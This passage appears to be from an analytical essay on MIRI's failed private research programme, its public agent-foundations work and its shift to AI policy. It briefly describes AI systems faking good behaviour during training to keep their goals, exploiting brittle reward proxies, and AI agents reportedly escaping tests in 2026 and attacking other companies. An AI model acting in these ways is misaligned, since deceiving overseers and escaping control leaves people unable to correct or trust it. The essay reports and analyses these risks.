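The employee, speaking only for himself, named two clear successes: agent foundations and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He called the private research push a failure, though he thought it had been worth trying. He had noticed that projects needed somebody with a clear and ambitious vision, and that small, clear projects succeeded more often than large, vague ones. On the budget, he said that MIRI decided whether something was worth doing and then looked for the money.

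The employee was more candid than MIRI had to be, and his two successes were both public, so any donor can judge them. But five years after MIRI gave up on the private work as its main effort, a donor could learn that it had produced almost nothing, but not how many people had worked on it or what it had cost. Those figures could hardly have helped anyone build a more powerful AI. The employee also said he could offer no comparisons to help an outsider judge MIRI's next projects, because MIRI meant to try things it had never done before.

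## What did the programme produce, and why did MIRI judge that it had failed?

MIRI's public reports on the new research directions describe no finished software, theorem or experiment. The closest thing to a result was a by-product, Soares's solution to the tiling agents problem, which MIRI left out of its report for 2020. Outsiders can follow the programme only through its leaders' yearly accounts of their progress.

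In its review of 2018, MIRI described this progress as "steady and significant" and in line with its high expectations, though slower than it wanted. It gave no examples. The same review lists more than twenty pieces of agent foundations research by title and grades the year's progress in each area.

Soares gave more detail in MIRI's 2019 fundraising appeal. He had "a sense of steady progress", meaning that each week he felt less confused than the week before. Typically, the researchers would get stuck on a problem, stare at it for hours, and then realise they had been thinking about it wrongly. Soares hoped that enough of this would lead to "particular exciting results on core AI alignment obstacles", and he expected some reasonably soon.

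This is candid but weak evidence, because a researcher who corrects a mistake feels less confused whether or not the theory leads anywhere. In 2018, Soares had wanted to attack such confusions "with software and experimentation", which should have provided a better check, but neither report described what any experiment had found. Soares also said that years can pass between sizeable results in this kind of research. If so, MIRI could not tell from a year without results whether it was on the right track.

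His one testable prediction was that exciting results would come soon. In December 2020, MIRI reported "limited progress", and Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed".

### What Soares meant by failure

Soares applied this verdict to the private research that had excited him most, the attempt to replace gradient descent with something easier to align. MIRI's senior staff had become more pessimistic about the programme as a whole, but Soares did not say whether the work on transparent cognition or the experiments with alignment problems had gone better. MIRI continued its agent foundations research, which the verdict did not cover.

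Soares also defined failure narrowly, saying the project had failed "in the sense that" he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not mention a missed milestone, a program that didn't work or an argument showing that the approach could not succeed. He and many colleagues still had some hope for the theory behind the research.

In December 2019 MIRI was planning to hire about ten more research staff to speed up the work, but a year later its leaders were looking for something else to do. MIRI attributed this to its senior staff growing more pessimistic "after pushing more on these lines of research". An outsider can't tell from this whether the staff had found a new problem or had simply waited another year for results that did not come.

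### Execution, difficulty or theory

Soares was unsure why the project had failed, but he named three possible causes: MIRI had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. These causes have very different implications for anyone considering a similar project.

If MIRI carried out the work badly, the theory could still be right, and a better-run group might succeed with it. There is some evidence of poor execution. Shlegeris had complained of a shortage of managers, and MIRI had blamed software development for some of the delay in 2018. A researcher formerly on MIRI's payroll later wrote that the organisation had a "not invented here" attitude and gave too little attention to existing fields such as learning theory and control theory. But successful projects have similar flaws, and the researcher's criticism may apply more to MIRI's mathematics than to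 its private code.

If the problem was simply very hard, no group would have done much better in three years. The work might still be worth doing, but only for people prepared to spend much longer on it. This explanation is plausible because the goal was ambitious. Researchers had spent decades improving gradient descent and the networks it trains, while MIRI had about 20 research staff to look for an alternative, and some of them worked on other things.

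If the theory was flawed, better management and more engineers would only have brought MIRI to a dead end sooner. The most valuable thing MIRI could then do for others would be to explain the flaw so they could avoid it. But MIRI had not published the theory, so outsiders could not look for the flaw or learn from it.

One would expect slow progress from any of these causes, and they could also have combined. For instance, a team with a slightly wrong theory and too few managers might take years to notice the error. Soares still had some hope for the theory, which suggests that he thought a basic flaw less likely than the other explanations, but he was not a neutral judge because he had helped to develop it. MIRI said that a rescue might involve "discovering and correcting failures in how we approached this research", which also points towards execution as the problem.

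The pandemic was probably not a major cause of the programme's failure. MIRI's researchers had moved into shared houses in rural areas, and many found they worked better there. According to MIRI, research felt faster, with shorter feedback cycles and more changes of direction as a result. The biggest change was the decision to turn away from the programme. If MIRI was right about the benefits, the move helped its leaders give up on the programme sooner.

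Shlegeris's next employer, Redwood Research, a new alignment laboratory in Berkeley, gave similar reasons why it might fail. Asked in a public question-and-answer session in October 2021 to imagine that by 2027 it had achieved nothing useful, Redwood said it might have organised its research badly, chosen projects that were too hard, or completed its projects and found that they didn't help, perhaps because it was confused about the alignment problem. It considered this last outcome a big risk. MIRI's programme never got far enough for anyone to find out whether a finished version would have been useful.

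Redwood's first project shows how much easier it is to explain a failure when the work is public. The team tried to build a filter that would reliably stop a language model from continuing a story with an injury. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (2026), a discussion with Greenblatt, Shlegeris said that the project had gone "kind of surprisingly badly", although a leading conference accepted the paper. He said that Redwood should have started with a month-long project, published earlier and tried more small projects. When he asked Ethan Perez whether the paper had helped with similar work at the AI company Anthropic, he learned that it had not had much influence.

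### The argument from a deadline

Soares gave another reason for stopping, which applied whichever cause was to blame. He felt the work was moving too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard alignment seemed. Because the field was "working under a deadline", he thought MIRI would do better to drop slow work and look for projects with a real chance of affecting how developers built the first AGI.

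This can justify giving up sound research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has a 60% chance of succeeding but needs another 20 years, and that there is a 20% chance that nobody will have built AGI by then. Its chance of succeeding in time is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%. A riskier project has only a 20% chance of succeeding but would take five years, and there is an 80% chance that AGI will take longer than that. Its chance of succeeding in time is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%, so it is the better choice even though it will probably fail.

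The comparison depends on having a better project, and MIRI did not have one. Soares wrote that MIRI was "regrouping" and searching for plans, and its research leaders were still pessimistic about most of the proposals they had seen from other groups. They were giving up a slow project for the chance of finding a faster one. That could be sensible, because trying to rescue the slow project would have taken Soares and Yudkowsky away from the search. But the case for giving up the project is weaker than it looks from the numbers above, since the search might take years or find nothing.

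The argument also counts against much of MIRI's other research. Agent foundations was slow and abstract too, and MIRI had never expected it to produce blueprints. MIRI may have thought it worth continuing because it cost less and could be useful to whoever eventually worked on alignment. A replacement for gradient descent, by contrast, had to be ready before the leading developers committed to another approach.

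Soares did not publish his estimate of when AGI would arrive or how many more years the programme needed. He may have reached his conclusion because he came to expect AGI sooner, thought the programme was progressing more slowly, or thought the problem was harder. The reason matters to other researchers, because if only his estimate of AGI's arrival had changed, somebody who expected AGI to take 50 years would have no reason to avoid MIRI's approach.

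### Departures and attempts at rescue

MIRI said that some of the staff who had worked on the programme were leaving, some were trying to rescue it and the rest were moving on to other experiments. It did not give numbers or names.

Shlegeris is the best known of those who left. According to Redwood Research, he has worked there since mid-2021. By that October, Redwood had ten staff and concentrated on making existing ideas for alignment work in practice, using the kind of machine learning that MIRI had hoped to replace. Shlegeris later recalled that Redwood grew out of another project, which he and several others decided to drop in mid-2021. MIRI remained on good terms with Redwood, helping to set up a shared office for it and other groups, and often suggesting that engineers who didn't suit MIRI's own unusual research apply there.

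Some of the people who did public research also eventually left. Evan Hubinger, who had explained his plans in *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, announced in January 2023 that he was joining Anthropic.

Attempts to rescue the programme continued for at least a year or two. In 2021 and 2022, according to Malo Bourgon, MIRI gave "smaller-scale support" to both agent foundations and the research programmes it had begun in 2017. In 2023 a MIRI employee said that, besides agent foundations, at least one other team had worked continuously since 2017. That team may have been what was left of the programme. MIRI's spending fell from a peak of $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest, to $5.4 million in 2022. Bourgon's update of January 2024 reported no results from the rescue attempts.

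### How MIRI graded its public research

MIRI published a good deal of other research during the private programme, and some of it can serve as a comparison. But MIRI warned in 2020 that its public work was "unrepresentative of our research as a whole", and it had given a similar warning about its 2018 results.

For several years MIRI had predicted how much progress it would make in each area and later graded the results. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) uses a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). Soares made the predictions for 2015 to 2017, and Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations research, made those for 2018. Each cell in this table gives the prediction, then the grade.

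| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded world-models (how an agent can model a world larger than itself) | 3, 5 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Decision theory | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Robust delegation (how to build a capable agent one can trust) | 3, 3 | 3, 4 | 1, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Subsystem alignment (how to stop parts of a system from pursuing goals of their own) | – | – | – | 2, 2 |
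| Other | – | – | – | 2, 2 |

The three older areas all received their lowest grades in 2018, but the grades don't measure the same thing every year, so they are weak evidence that the new programme had drawn talent away from agent foundations. For 2018, Garrabrant graded only the progress that MIRI's published work represented, and more of the research had stayed private than he had expected. The earlier grades also covered results that MIRI had not yet written up but intended to publish. He also counted one of the better results on world-models towards 2017, because Sam Eisenstat had found it that year, although MIRI published it in 2018.

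The older predictions look more accurate than they were because MIRI later merged several research areas. In 2016, the machine-learning agenda fell short of MIRI's forecasts, while research on how an agent could trust a more intelligent successor did better than expected. MIRI now groups both under robust delegation, so the errors largely cancel out.

MIRI made no predictions for 2019 because it could not tell what it would decide to disclose. Outsiders therefore lost the only forecasts they could compare with MIRI's results. MIRI never publicly graded the private programme's results against forecasts.

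### Embedded agency and infra-Bayesianism

MIRI's biggest publication of 2018 was an essay by Garrabrant and Abram Demski, later published as the paper *Embedded Agency* (2019). It presents the problems of agent foundations as aspects of a single difficulty, which is that nobody knows how to describe good reasoning by an agent that is part of its own world.

One of these problems concerns learning. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses and gives each a probability. As evidence arrives, it moves probability towards the hypotheses that predicted the evidence best. If the list contains the truth, the agent is guaranteed to predict well. Suppose it gives the true hypothesis *h* a starting probability π(*h*) of 1/8. The agent then assigns any sequence of observations at least an eighth of the probability that *h* assigns it. If loss is measured as the negative base-2 logarithm of the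 probability assigned to what happened, the agent's total loss can exceed that of *h* by at most log₂ 8, or three bits, however many observations it makes.

The guarantee fails if the true hypothesis is not on the agent's list. For example, an agent watching flips of a fair coin might consider only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 60% or that it is 40%. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The agent will become almost certain of one hypothesis, then of the other, and will keep switching between them forever. The list of an agent inside the world always lacks the true hypothesis, because the agent is too small to hold a complete description of a world that includes itself.

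Garrabrant and Demski don't solve this problem. They compare themselves to a theorist who offers a programmer an abstract model. When the programmer objects that it would never run, the theorist replies that running it was not the point. The essay mainly gave other people a clear statement of what MIRI was trying to understand.

In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel proposed a partial solution called infra-Bayesianism. Their agent can use a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and it chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result over that set. Suppose taking an umbrella is worth 6 points in rain and 8 when it is dry, while leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 when it is dry. A Bayesian who puts the chance of rain at 20% leaves the umbrella at home, because that is worth 8 points on average and taking it is worth 7.6. An agent that knows only that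 the chance is between 20% and 60% judges both choices at 60%, the worst case for each. It takes the umbrella, because that is then worth 6.8 points on average and leaving it is worth 4.

Sets of distributions help when an agent cannot fully describe the real world, because a hypothesis can now describe only part of it. For example, an agent can consider the hypothesis that every second digit in a stream is zero and assume nothing about the others. This hypothesis is the set of all distributions that fit the pattern. The real world may belong to that set even if it is far too complicated for the agent to describe. However, an agent that always prepares for the worst case will sometimes pass up good opportunities.

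This work has since appeared in mainstream academic venues. In 2025 Kosoy published a paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* on a version of the standard problem of finding the best of several slot machines. In her version, some of the uncertainty about the payouts never goes away. She published another paper at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2026. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) cites both. Others have begun to build learning agents on the same principles, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports the result stated in its title. After six years the theory has a modest following, and nobody has yet used it to align a powerful AI system.

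### Cartesian frames

MIRI considered infra-Bayesianism one of its two most interesting public projects of 2020. The other was Garrabrant's work on Cartesian frames, in which he questions where an agent ends and its environment begins.

In the usual model of an agent, this boundary is given in advance. The agent receives inputs and produces outputs through a fixed channel, and everything else is the environment. A Cartesian frame is more like a table in which each row is something the agent could do, each column is a way the environment could be, and each cell is the resulting world. With rows for "take the umbrella" and "leave it" and columns for "rain" and "dry", the table has four possible worlds.

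One can draw many such tables over the same set of worlds. For example, a company could be the agent in one and an employee the agent in another. Garrabrant worked out when one agent counts as part of another, and how to describe the order of events when an agent's choice depends on somebody's prediction of it. MIRI valued the framework because it thought research often stalls when people lack a simple way to write down their intuitions and test them.

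### Risks from Learned Optimization

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), the paper Larks had called excellent, was about what happens inside a trained system. Training is a search for a program that scores well on some objective. Hubinger and his co-authors pointed out that this program may itself search for ways to achieve a goal, and that its goal may differ from the training objective. They called such a program a *mesa-optimizer*.

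If every exit in a set of training mazes is red, a program that learns to plan routes to red things will get a perfect score. Its error appears only in a maze with a green exit and a red wall. A developer therefore has to choose the right training objective and also make sure that the system pursues it. The paper called the second problem "inner alignment". It also described a worse possibility, in which a system that understands its situation behaves well during training so that nobody will change its goal.

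MIRI was delighted with the discussion and research that followed. Garrabrant thought the paper was as important as "Embedded Agency" for explaining the main difficulties of alignment. By the end of 2020, Hubinger had used its ideas to compare 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI.

Some recent evidence supports the paper's broader concern. In December 2025 Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, argued that events were bearing out MIRI's old warnings about deception, "hacking and brittle proxies" in AI systems. Such behaviour shows that a system can pursue something its developers did not intend, but not that the system is a mesa-optimizer. A system may exploit a badly chosen training objective because its training rewarded that, and a habit can look like a goal even if the system does no search.

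Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who recorded the podcast with Shlegeris in 2025, gave a reason to doubt that hidden search was common at that time. Language models did much of their difficult reasoning in written steps that people could broadly follow, and Greenblatt saw few cases in which a model had clearly done many steps of general reasoning internally before producing its next word. If these models were searching for plans, they were probably doing much of it in text. But he thought developers might later switch to models that reason in strings of numbers nobody can read, which would make the paper's scenario much harder to rule out.

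### Who wrote the public work

None of the engineers MIRI hired for the private programme was an author on the four projects, which had between one and five authors each. Garrabrant and Demski worked on agent foundations. Kosoy was a research associate, a role MIRI did not count as research staff, and Appel had been a contractor and summer intern. Hubinger was an intern when he worked on the learned optimization paper. His co-authors were Garrabrant and three outside collaborators, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik and Joar Skalse.

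This does not mean that small teams were more productive, because these are the best-known public projects, and Garrabrant's low grades for 2018 are a reminder that most of MIRI's public research attracted much less attention. The authors also had an easier task in one respect, since an essay that states a problem clearly is useful as soon as somebody understands it, while a half-built alternative to gradient descent may be useless. But MIRI's leaders knew about both kinds of work, and by the end of 2020 they were recommending the public projects to readers and giving up on the private one.

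### Later verdicts

People connected with MIRI have not become more positive about the private programme since 2020. Bourgon wrote in 2024 that the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed. In the podcast, Shlegeris recalled that by 2021 MIRI had "kind of given up on" the big project he had been working on.

Sabien, the employee who answered a donor's questions in December 2025, said that "the research push of 2020/2021" had been "absolutely the right bet" but had resulted in "(essentially) nothing". He described it as an ambitious project in which many people worked on a speculative idea that might have been amazing.

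Sabien's dates leave some doubt about which project he meant, since the programme began in 2017. The programme fits the rest of his description, though, and MIRI's team was at its largest in 2020. MIRI (2024) says that it started to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, so Sabien may have dated the push by its end. He was probably not thinking of a later team that included Thomas Kwa. Kwa (2023), in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, says he was there from September 2022 to September 2023 and the team began with three people. Sabien most likely meant the 2017 programme in its final phase, but he could have meant one of the attempts to rescue or replace it.

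The lack of results does not refute Sabien, because a bet can be right and still fail. Whether this one was right depends on the chance of success that MIRI saw at the time, which it never published, and on what else it could have done with the money. Sabien added that MIRI's staff seem to be "actually pretty calibrated" when they estimate a project's chance of working out. MIRI's public grades give this claim only mixed support, though they are a poor test of it because they measure something different. MIRI's predictions matched its later grades in eight of 14 cases. They were too pessimistic in three and too optimistic in three, and all three overestimates were for 2018.

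## How did MIRI move from research to policy?

MIRI's leaders gave up on the private programme as their main work in December 2020. MIRI then tried several smaller efforts, most of them still technical, before shifting its strategy toward policy in 2023. It announced the change in January 2024. *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* says technical research stopped being the main focus in about 2022.

### Looking for another plan

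According to Bourgon's strategy update of January 2024, MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for more promising plans and discussing the danger from AI with other researchers. It published many of these discussions. In late 2021 Yudkowsky argued at length with Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI to found the Alignment Research Center, about whether AI would improve gradually or in sudden jumps. They looked for an event they would forecast differently, and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave an AI less than an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%.

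Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely as Christiano had, so the result should at least double the odds in favour of the view behind Yudkowsky's forecast. But it was a single event, and neither man had expected it.

In November 2021 MIRI also announced the Visible Thoughts Project to collect a new kind of training data, interactive stories in which the author wrote down the thinking behind each passage. It offered $200,000 in prizes for the first samples and a further $1 million to anyone who could produce the data on a larger scale. A language model trained on such stories might learn to write out its own thinking, which developers could then read and try to change. The private programme had tried to replace gradient descent, whereas this project was meant to make systems trained with it easier to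 inspect. The main weakness of this approach is that a model's written thoughts may not determine its next sentence.

None of this made MIRI more hopeful. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". On 1 April 2022 he posted a mock announcement that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity die with dignity. Almost two years later, readers were still arguing about whether he had misrepresented MIRI's real plans. MIRI did little to clear this up, since it stopped sending its newsletter in July 2022 and resumed with MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024).

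### A small team under Soares

MIRI also kept trying conceptual research with new people. In September 2022 Kwa started work there with Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett, and James Lucassen, Thomas Larsen and Jeremy Gillen joined the following year. They set out to understand what Soares calls the "sharp left turn", the danger that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations while its good behaviour does not. They later tried instead to understand how an idealised mind would pursue its goals.

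Soares talked to the team for about four hours a day in one week of every six. That averages more than three hours a week, but the team could follow a bad idea for five weeks before he saw it. Kwa would have preferred a short weekly meeting, which Soares said would be a greater burden on him. Barnett thought the team had often lost months on work that Soares did not consider promising.

Gillen described one line of work that he thought was fairly typical. He wanted the simplest possible model of an agent that could learn more about the world without its goal changing meaning. He began with a Bayes net, a network of variables that records how the probability of each depends on others. The agent could replace one part of the network with something more detailed without changing the part that defined its goal. Barnett noticed that this agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. To do that, it would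 need a model of its own future planning, so that it could predict what it would later conclude and how it would then act. This brought them back to a problem from MIRI's 2014 agenda. Gillen came away with more respect for the old work, including logical induction, but said the exercise had produced no insights that were new to other people.

Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" by the team's output. The team had found too few concrete problems to work on, and it was not clear to him how the research would help. He realised this around March 2023 and cut his hours to a quarter. He blamed the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual methods and the difficulty of talking to Soares. Soares became visibly distressed when he thought someone had misunderstood, and Kwa felt that this had taught the team to disagree with him less. Even so, Kwa thought the team would definitely not have done better without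 Soares, because the point of the project was to learn how Soares thought.

Secrecy made the work harder. Soares did not tell the team most of his detailed ideas because he thought they were too close to insights that could make AI more powerful, and that the team was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk. Members could not share what he did tell them outside the group without his approval. They would also have had to work out which parts of their own ideas came from his before publishing them, which Kwa said strongly discouraged them from sharing anything.

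Kwa also wrote that when the team finally talked to Shlegeris, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner.

His colleagues were less negative. Gillen had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life and found the secrecy rules reasonable, though he called the project a failure "by the standard of actually solving any part of alignment". Hebbar was still working on a direction he said he would not have found without Soares. Barnett placed himself between Kwa and Gillen. He was disappointed by the lack of progress but thought he had become much better at seeing why a proposal would fail. He also wondered whether the technical problem was too hard and whether people who shared MIRI's view should "just do communications and politics instead".

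### What changed in 2023

By then MIRI had started to do so. Bourgon said MIRI changed because it had less hope that anybody would find a technical solution in time and more hope that governments would act.

The first was partly a response to new AI systems. GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, and GPT-4 impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected. They took this as a sign that AGI might need few or no further algorithmic advances. In autumn 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers about when AGI would arrive. The median answer was nine years (about 2032), and the mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person answered 52.

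The public's reaction surprised MIRI more. In February 2023 Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast Bankless, and in March *Time* published his call for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. His article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, spoke publicly about the danger. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When Bourgon attended a US Senate forum on AI that year, Senator Chuck Schumer opened it by asking participants how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

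MIRI had not yet settled on how to describe itself. In his *Written statement* (2023) for the forum, dated 29 November, Bourgon still told the senators that MIRI studied the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe. Within about six weeks, he announced that policy and communications would probably come first.

The failure of the private programme does not by itself explain MIRI's move to policy. Afterwards, MIRI spent two years looking mainly for another technical plan, and Bourgon wrote that until recently it had placed much more hope in alignment research than in an international agreement. MIRI also did not turn to governments in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, although Yudkowsky was already deeply pessimistic. In 2023 there was new evidence that politicians and the public might listen, mostly from events outside MIRI.

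But if the programme had been going well, MIRI's leaders would have had a strong reason to continue it, whatever the public thought of ChatGPT. Its failure also contributed to their pessimism about technical work, since MIRI counted its own research among the field's inadequate progress. Money played little part in the move, because MIRI had received enough in 2020 and 2021 to go six years without a fundraiser and could have paid for more research if its leaders had thought any was promising.

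### The 2024 strategy and its critics

Bourgon's update listed three objectives. The first was policy, meaning an international agreement to stop progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could secure it. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. The second objective was communications, mainly as a way of achieving the policy goal. The third was research, which included work that supported the other two.

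Bourgon wrote that such efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of looked worse.

MIRI (2024) was blunter when it explained its communications strategy under the heading "Shut it Down". It wanted major powers to end the development of frontier AI worldwide and believed that nothing less would be enough. It acknowledged that policymakers mostly work by compromise, which makes it awkward to bring them a demand that MIRI thinks nobody can safely weaken.

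Bourgon's update also recorded a dissent from someone at MIRI who accepted a short-term push for regulation but thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. They wanted more empirical researchers and more technical work that could support regulation, for example on safety standards and how to measure whether a system meets them. They thought the most critical gap was in technical arguments that could convince government scientists and decision-makers at AI companies. Over the next one to three years, they expected more from persuading those companies than from regulation.

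Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum mostly welcomed the change, but some doubted that MIRI could carry it out. One pointed out that MIRI had probably recruited its staff for their technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment, while policy and outreach need quite different skills. Another asked how confident MIRI was that a foundational research group could make a difference in policy at all. A third predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would only discourage people from doing technical research.

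MIRI partly answered the first doubt by hiring researchers for a new Technical Governance Team, which studies how governments could monitor and halt AI development. This was part of what the dissenter had asked for. The team's early work included a response to a US government request for information about buying AI, according to MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024). Barnett joined this team. The third prediction is harder to judge, but within months MIRI had at least stopped funding its best-known line of research.

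### The end of the agent foundations team

In mid-2024 MIRI announced that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored the team, but as AI advanced they had grown more pessimistic about its chances of producing significant results in time. MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it raise its own restricted funds under MIRI's legal umbrella, before deciding to part ways.

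Soares had made a similar argument about time against the private programme in 2020, and MIRI now applied it to agent foundations too. The immediate cause was AI companies' rapid progress, not any problem with the private work.

Abram Demski, who co-wrote "Embedded Agency", lost his job when MIRI "eliminated" his team, as he put it in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024). The discussions that led to this decision, and later the search for jobs and grants, took up much of his research time in the first half of the year. In August he still had no funding.

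One LessWrong reader thought the decision was inconsistent. He argued that a pause in AI development is useful because researchers can use the extra time, so an organisation campaigning for one should want to support work on the remaining problems. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular. This reply only partly answers the objection, because the leaders' stated worry was that results would come too late, and a long pause would remove that worry.

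Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision but changed his mind after talking to the team. He concluded that its members would be better off raising their own money and setting their own agenda than staying in an organisation that had lost hope in their work. He was helping them find a legal sponsor, though they had not yet agreed on a leader or a common plan.

### The book and the draft agreement

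In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. MIRI said several members of Congress had told it the book influenced their thinking, and that its conversations with policymakers had become more productive. It also said producing and promoting the book had cost far more than any income from it.

The governance team had meanwhile been working out what a halt would require. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Barnett and Aaron Scher, compares four ways the world could respond to advanced AI:

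- Governments continue with light regulation, roughly as they do today.
- The United States runs a national project to build advanced AI first.
- Countries hold one another back through sabotage and threats.
- Governments build an off switch and then agree to a halt.

Barnett and Scher argue that every course except the last carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. By December 2025 the team had published a draft international agreement to implement a halt, and Bourgon had testified to a committee of Canada's House of Commons, according to MIRI (2025). The draft would limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI, have inspectors monitor large groups of AI chips, and restrict research that could make training more efficient. MIRI, which had once withheld its own results because they might speed up AI, was now asking governments to impose a related restriction on everyone.

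A bestseller shows that a research group can learn to attract attention, but the critics doubted more than that. MIRI wants a worldwide halt, and governments have not agreed to one. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) quotes Senator Bernie Sanders telling a public forum in April 2026 that the Senate had held "no serious discussion about this existential threat".

Public concern rose sharply later that year, though the immediate causes came from outside MIRI. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September over the danger of extinction, and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Over the summer, AI agents had also escaped from tests at OpenAI and attacked other companies. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounted these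 escapes on the book's first anniversary. MIRI had spent years making such warnings familiar, which may have affected how people interpreted the events, but its influence is hard to separate from that of the events themselves.

MIRI now publishes far more often than it did as a private research group. AI StopWatch, which it launched in 2026, publishes news and commentary daily on subjects including jobs and privacy. The governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning that summer. In November MIRI launched an advertising campaign, *Do not accept*, which presents the risks of AI as terms and conditions that the public never agreed to.

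In *rcc's Shortform*, LessWrong member rcc (2026) was glad that MIRI was paying for such a campaign but doubted that it would persuade anyone new. The film does not define superintelligence or explain why it would be dangerous, so in rcc's view its emotional appeal mainly convinces people that extinction would be bad, which they already believed. Another member thought it was fine, because many people already distrust AI companies.

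### Money and staff

Before its December 2025 fundraiser, MIRI did not know whether people who had funded its research would also fund its policy work. The fundraiser, its first since 2019, raised $3.4 million toward a $6 million goal. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about $1.8 million came from about 350 donors and $1.6 million from a Survival and Flourishing Fund matching grant. Returning donors gave 62% of the individual donations, so at least some earlier supporters accepted the change. These figures do not show how many others had stopped giving.

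Two gifts in early 2026 mattered much more. An anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Together with the fundraiser, they roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. Moskovitz and his wife founded Good Ventures, the main funder behind Open Philanthropy, so much of the money for the research expansion had come from the same fortune. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists Open Philanthropy's total donations as $15.9 million.

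Before these gifts, MIRI expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, slightly more than in 2020, its peak research year. Its communications team had about seven full-time staff, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and planned to hire more. MIRI budgeted $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. The research budget covers most of the governance work, so it is a poor measure of spending on alignment. MIRI described its remaining in-house alignment research only as "a small amount".

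## Does adding people speed up conceptual research?

MIRI expanded because it believed that more staff would bring faster progress. In the 2018 post inviting engineers to apply, Nate Soares wrote that work on the new directions was "more scalable in researcher hours" than MIRI's earlier research. He also gave a reason to doubt that more staff would help, writing that naming the alignment problem precisely was "likely to be a serial challenge" and that such advances regularly came from small communities.

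The claim that the work scaled supported hiring, and the claim that it was serial supported not spending effort on drawing the wider field towards MIRI's problems. But if every step has to wait for the one before it, it isn't obvious why ten more people inside MIRI would help when hundreds outside would not.

### How serial work can still use more people

Research is serial when people cannot ask one question until somebody has answered another. Once Garrabrant and his co-authors had defined a logical inductor, for example, others could ask whether an agent could use one to make good decisions. Nobody could have worked on that question in 2013, however many mathematicians MIRI had employed, because the definition did not yet exist.

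Engineers could still shorten the time between one insight and the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher needs three weeks to come up with an idea and one programmer needs six weeks to build a test of it, so each round takes nine weeks. If three programmers can divide the building evenly, the test takes two weeks and the round takes five. Ten rounds then take 50 weeks instead of 90, even though each round can start only after the last one ends. With six programmers a round takes four weeks, and no number of programmers can bring it below three.

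On this reading, Soares did not contradict himself, because the insights have to come in a certain order but the time between them can change. The reading also fits his plan for the engineers to build quick tests of the researchers' intuitions.

However, hiring more programmers saves much time only if building takes up most of each round. If the researcher needs eight weeks to think and the programmer needs one week to build, two extra programmers shorten the round from nine weeks to eight and a third. MIRI never published how its time was split between thinking and building. But in 2019 Soares was disappointed by how much of his time had gone into sorting out his ideas, which suggests that the thinking took longer than he had expected.

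Soares used historical examples to argue that small communities make these advances. Besides Michael Faraday and James Clerk Maxwell, he mentioned Archimedes, who did useful work in calculus some two thousand years before anyone turned it into a method that others could learn. But until the twentieth century nearly all scientific communities were small, so nearly every advance came from a small one. Soares also listed the slow acceptance of complex numbers as an example of deconfusion. That work was slow and serial, as he claimed, but no single small group did it. Gerolamo Cardano used complex numbers in 1545, Carl Friedrich Gauss was still defending them in 1831, and mathematicians in several countries contributed in between.

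### Amdahl's law

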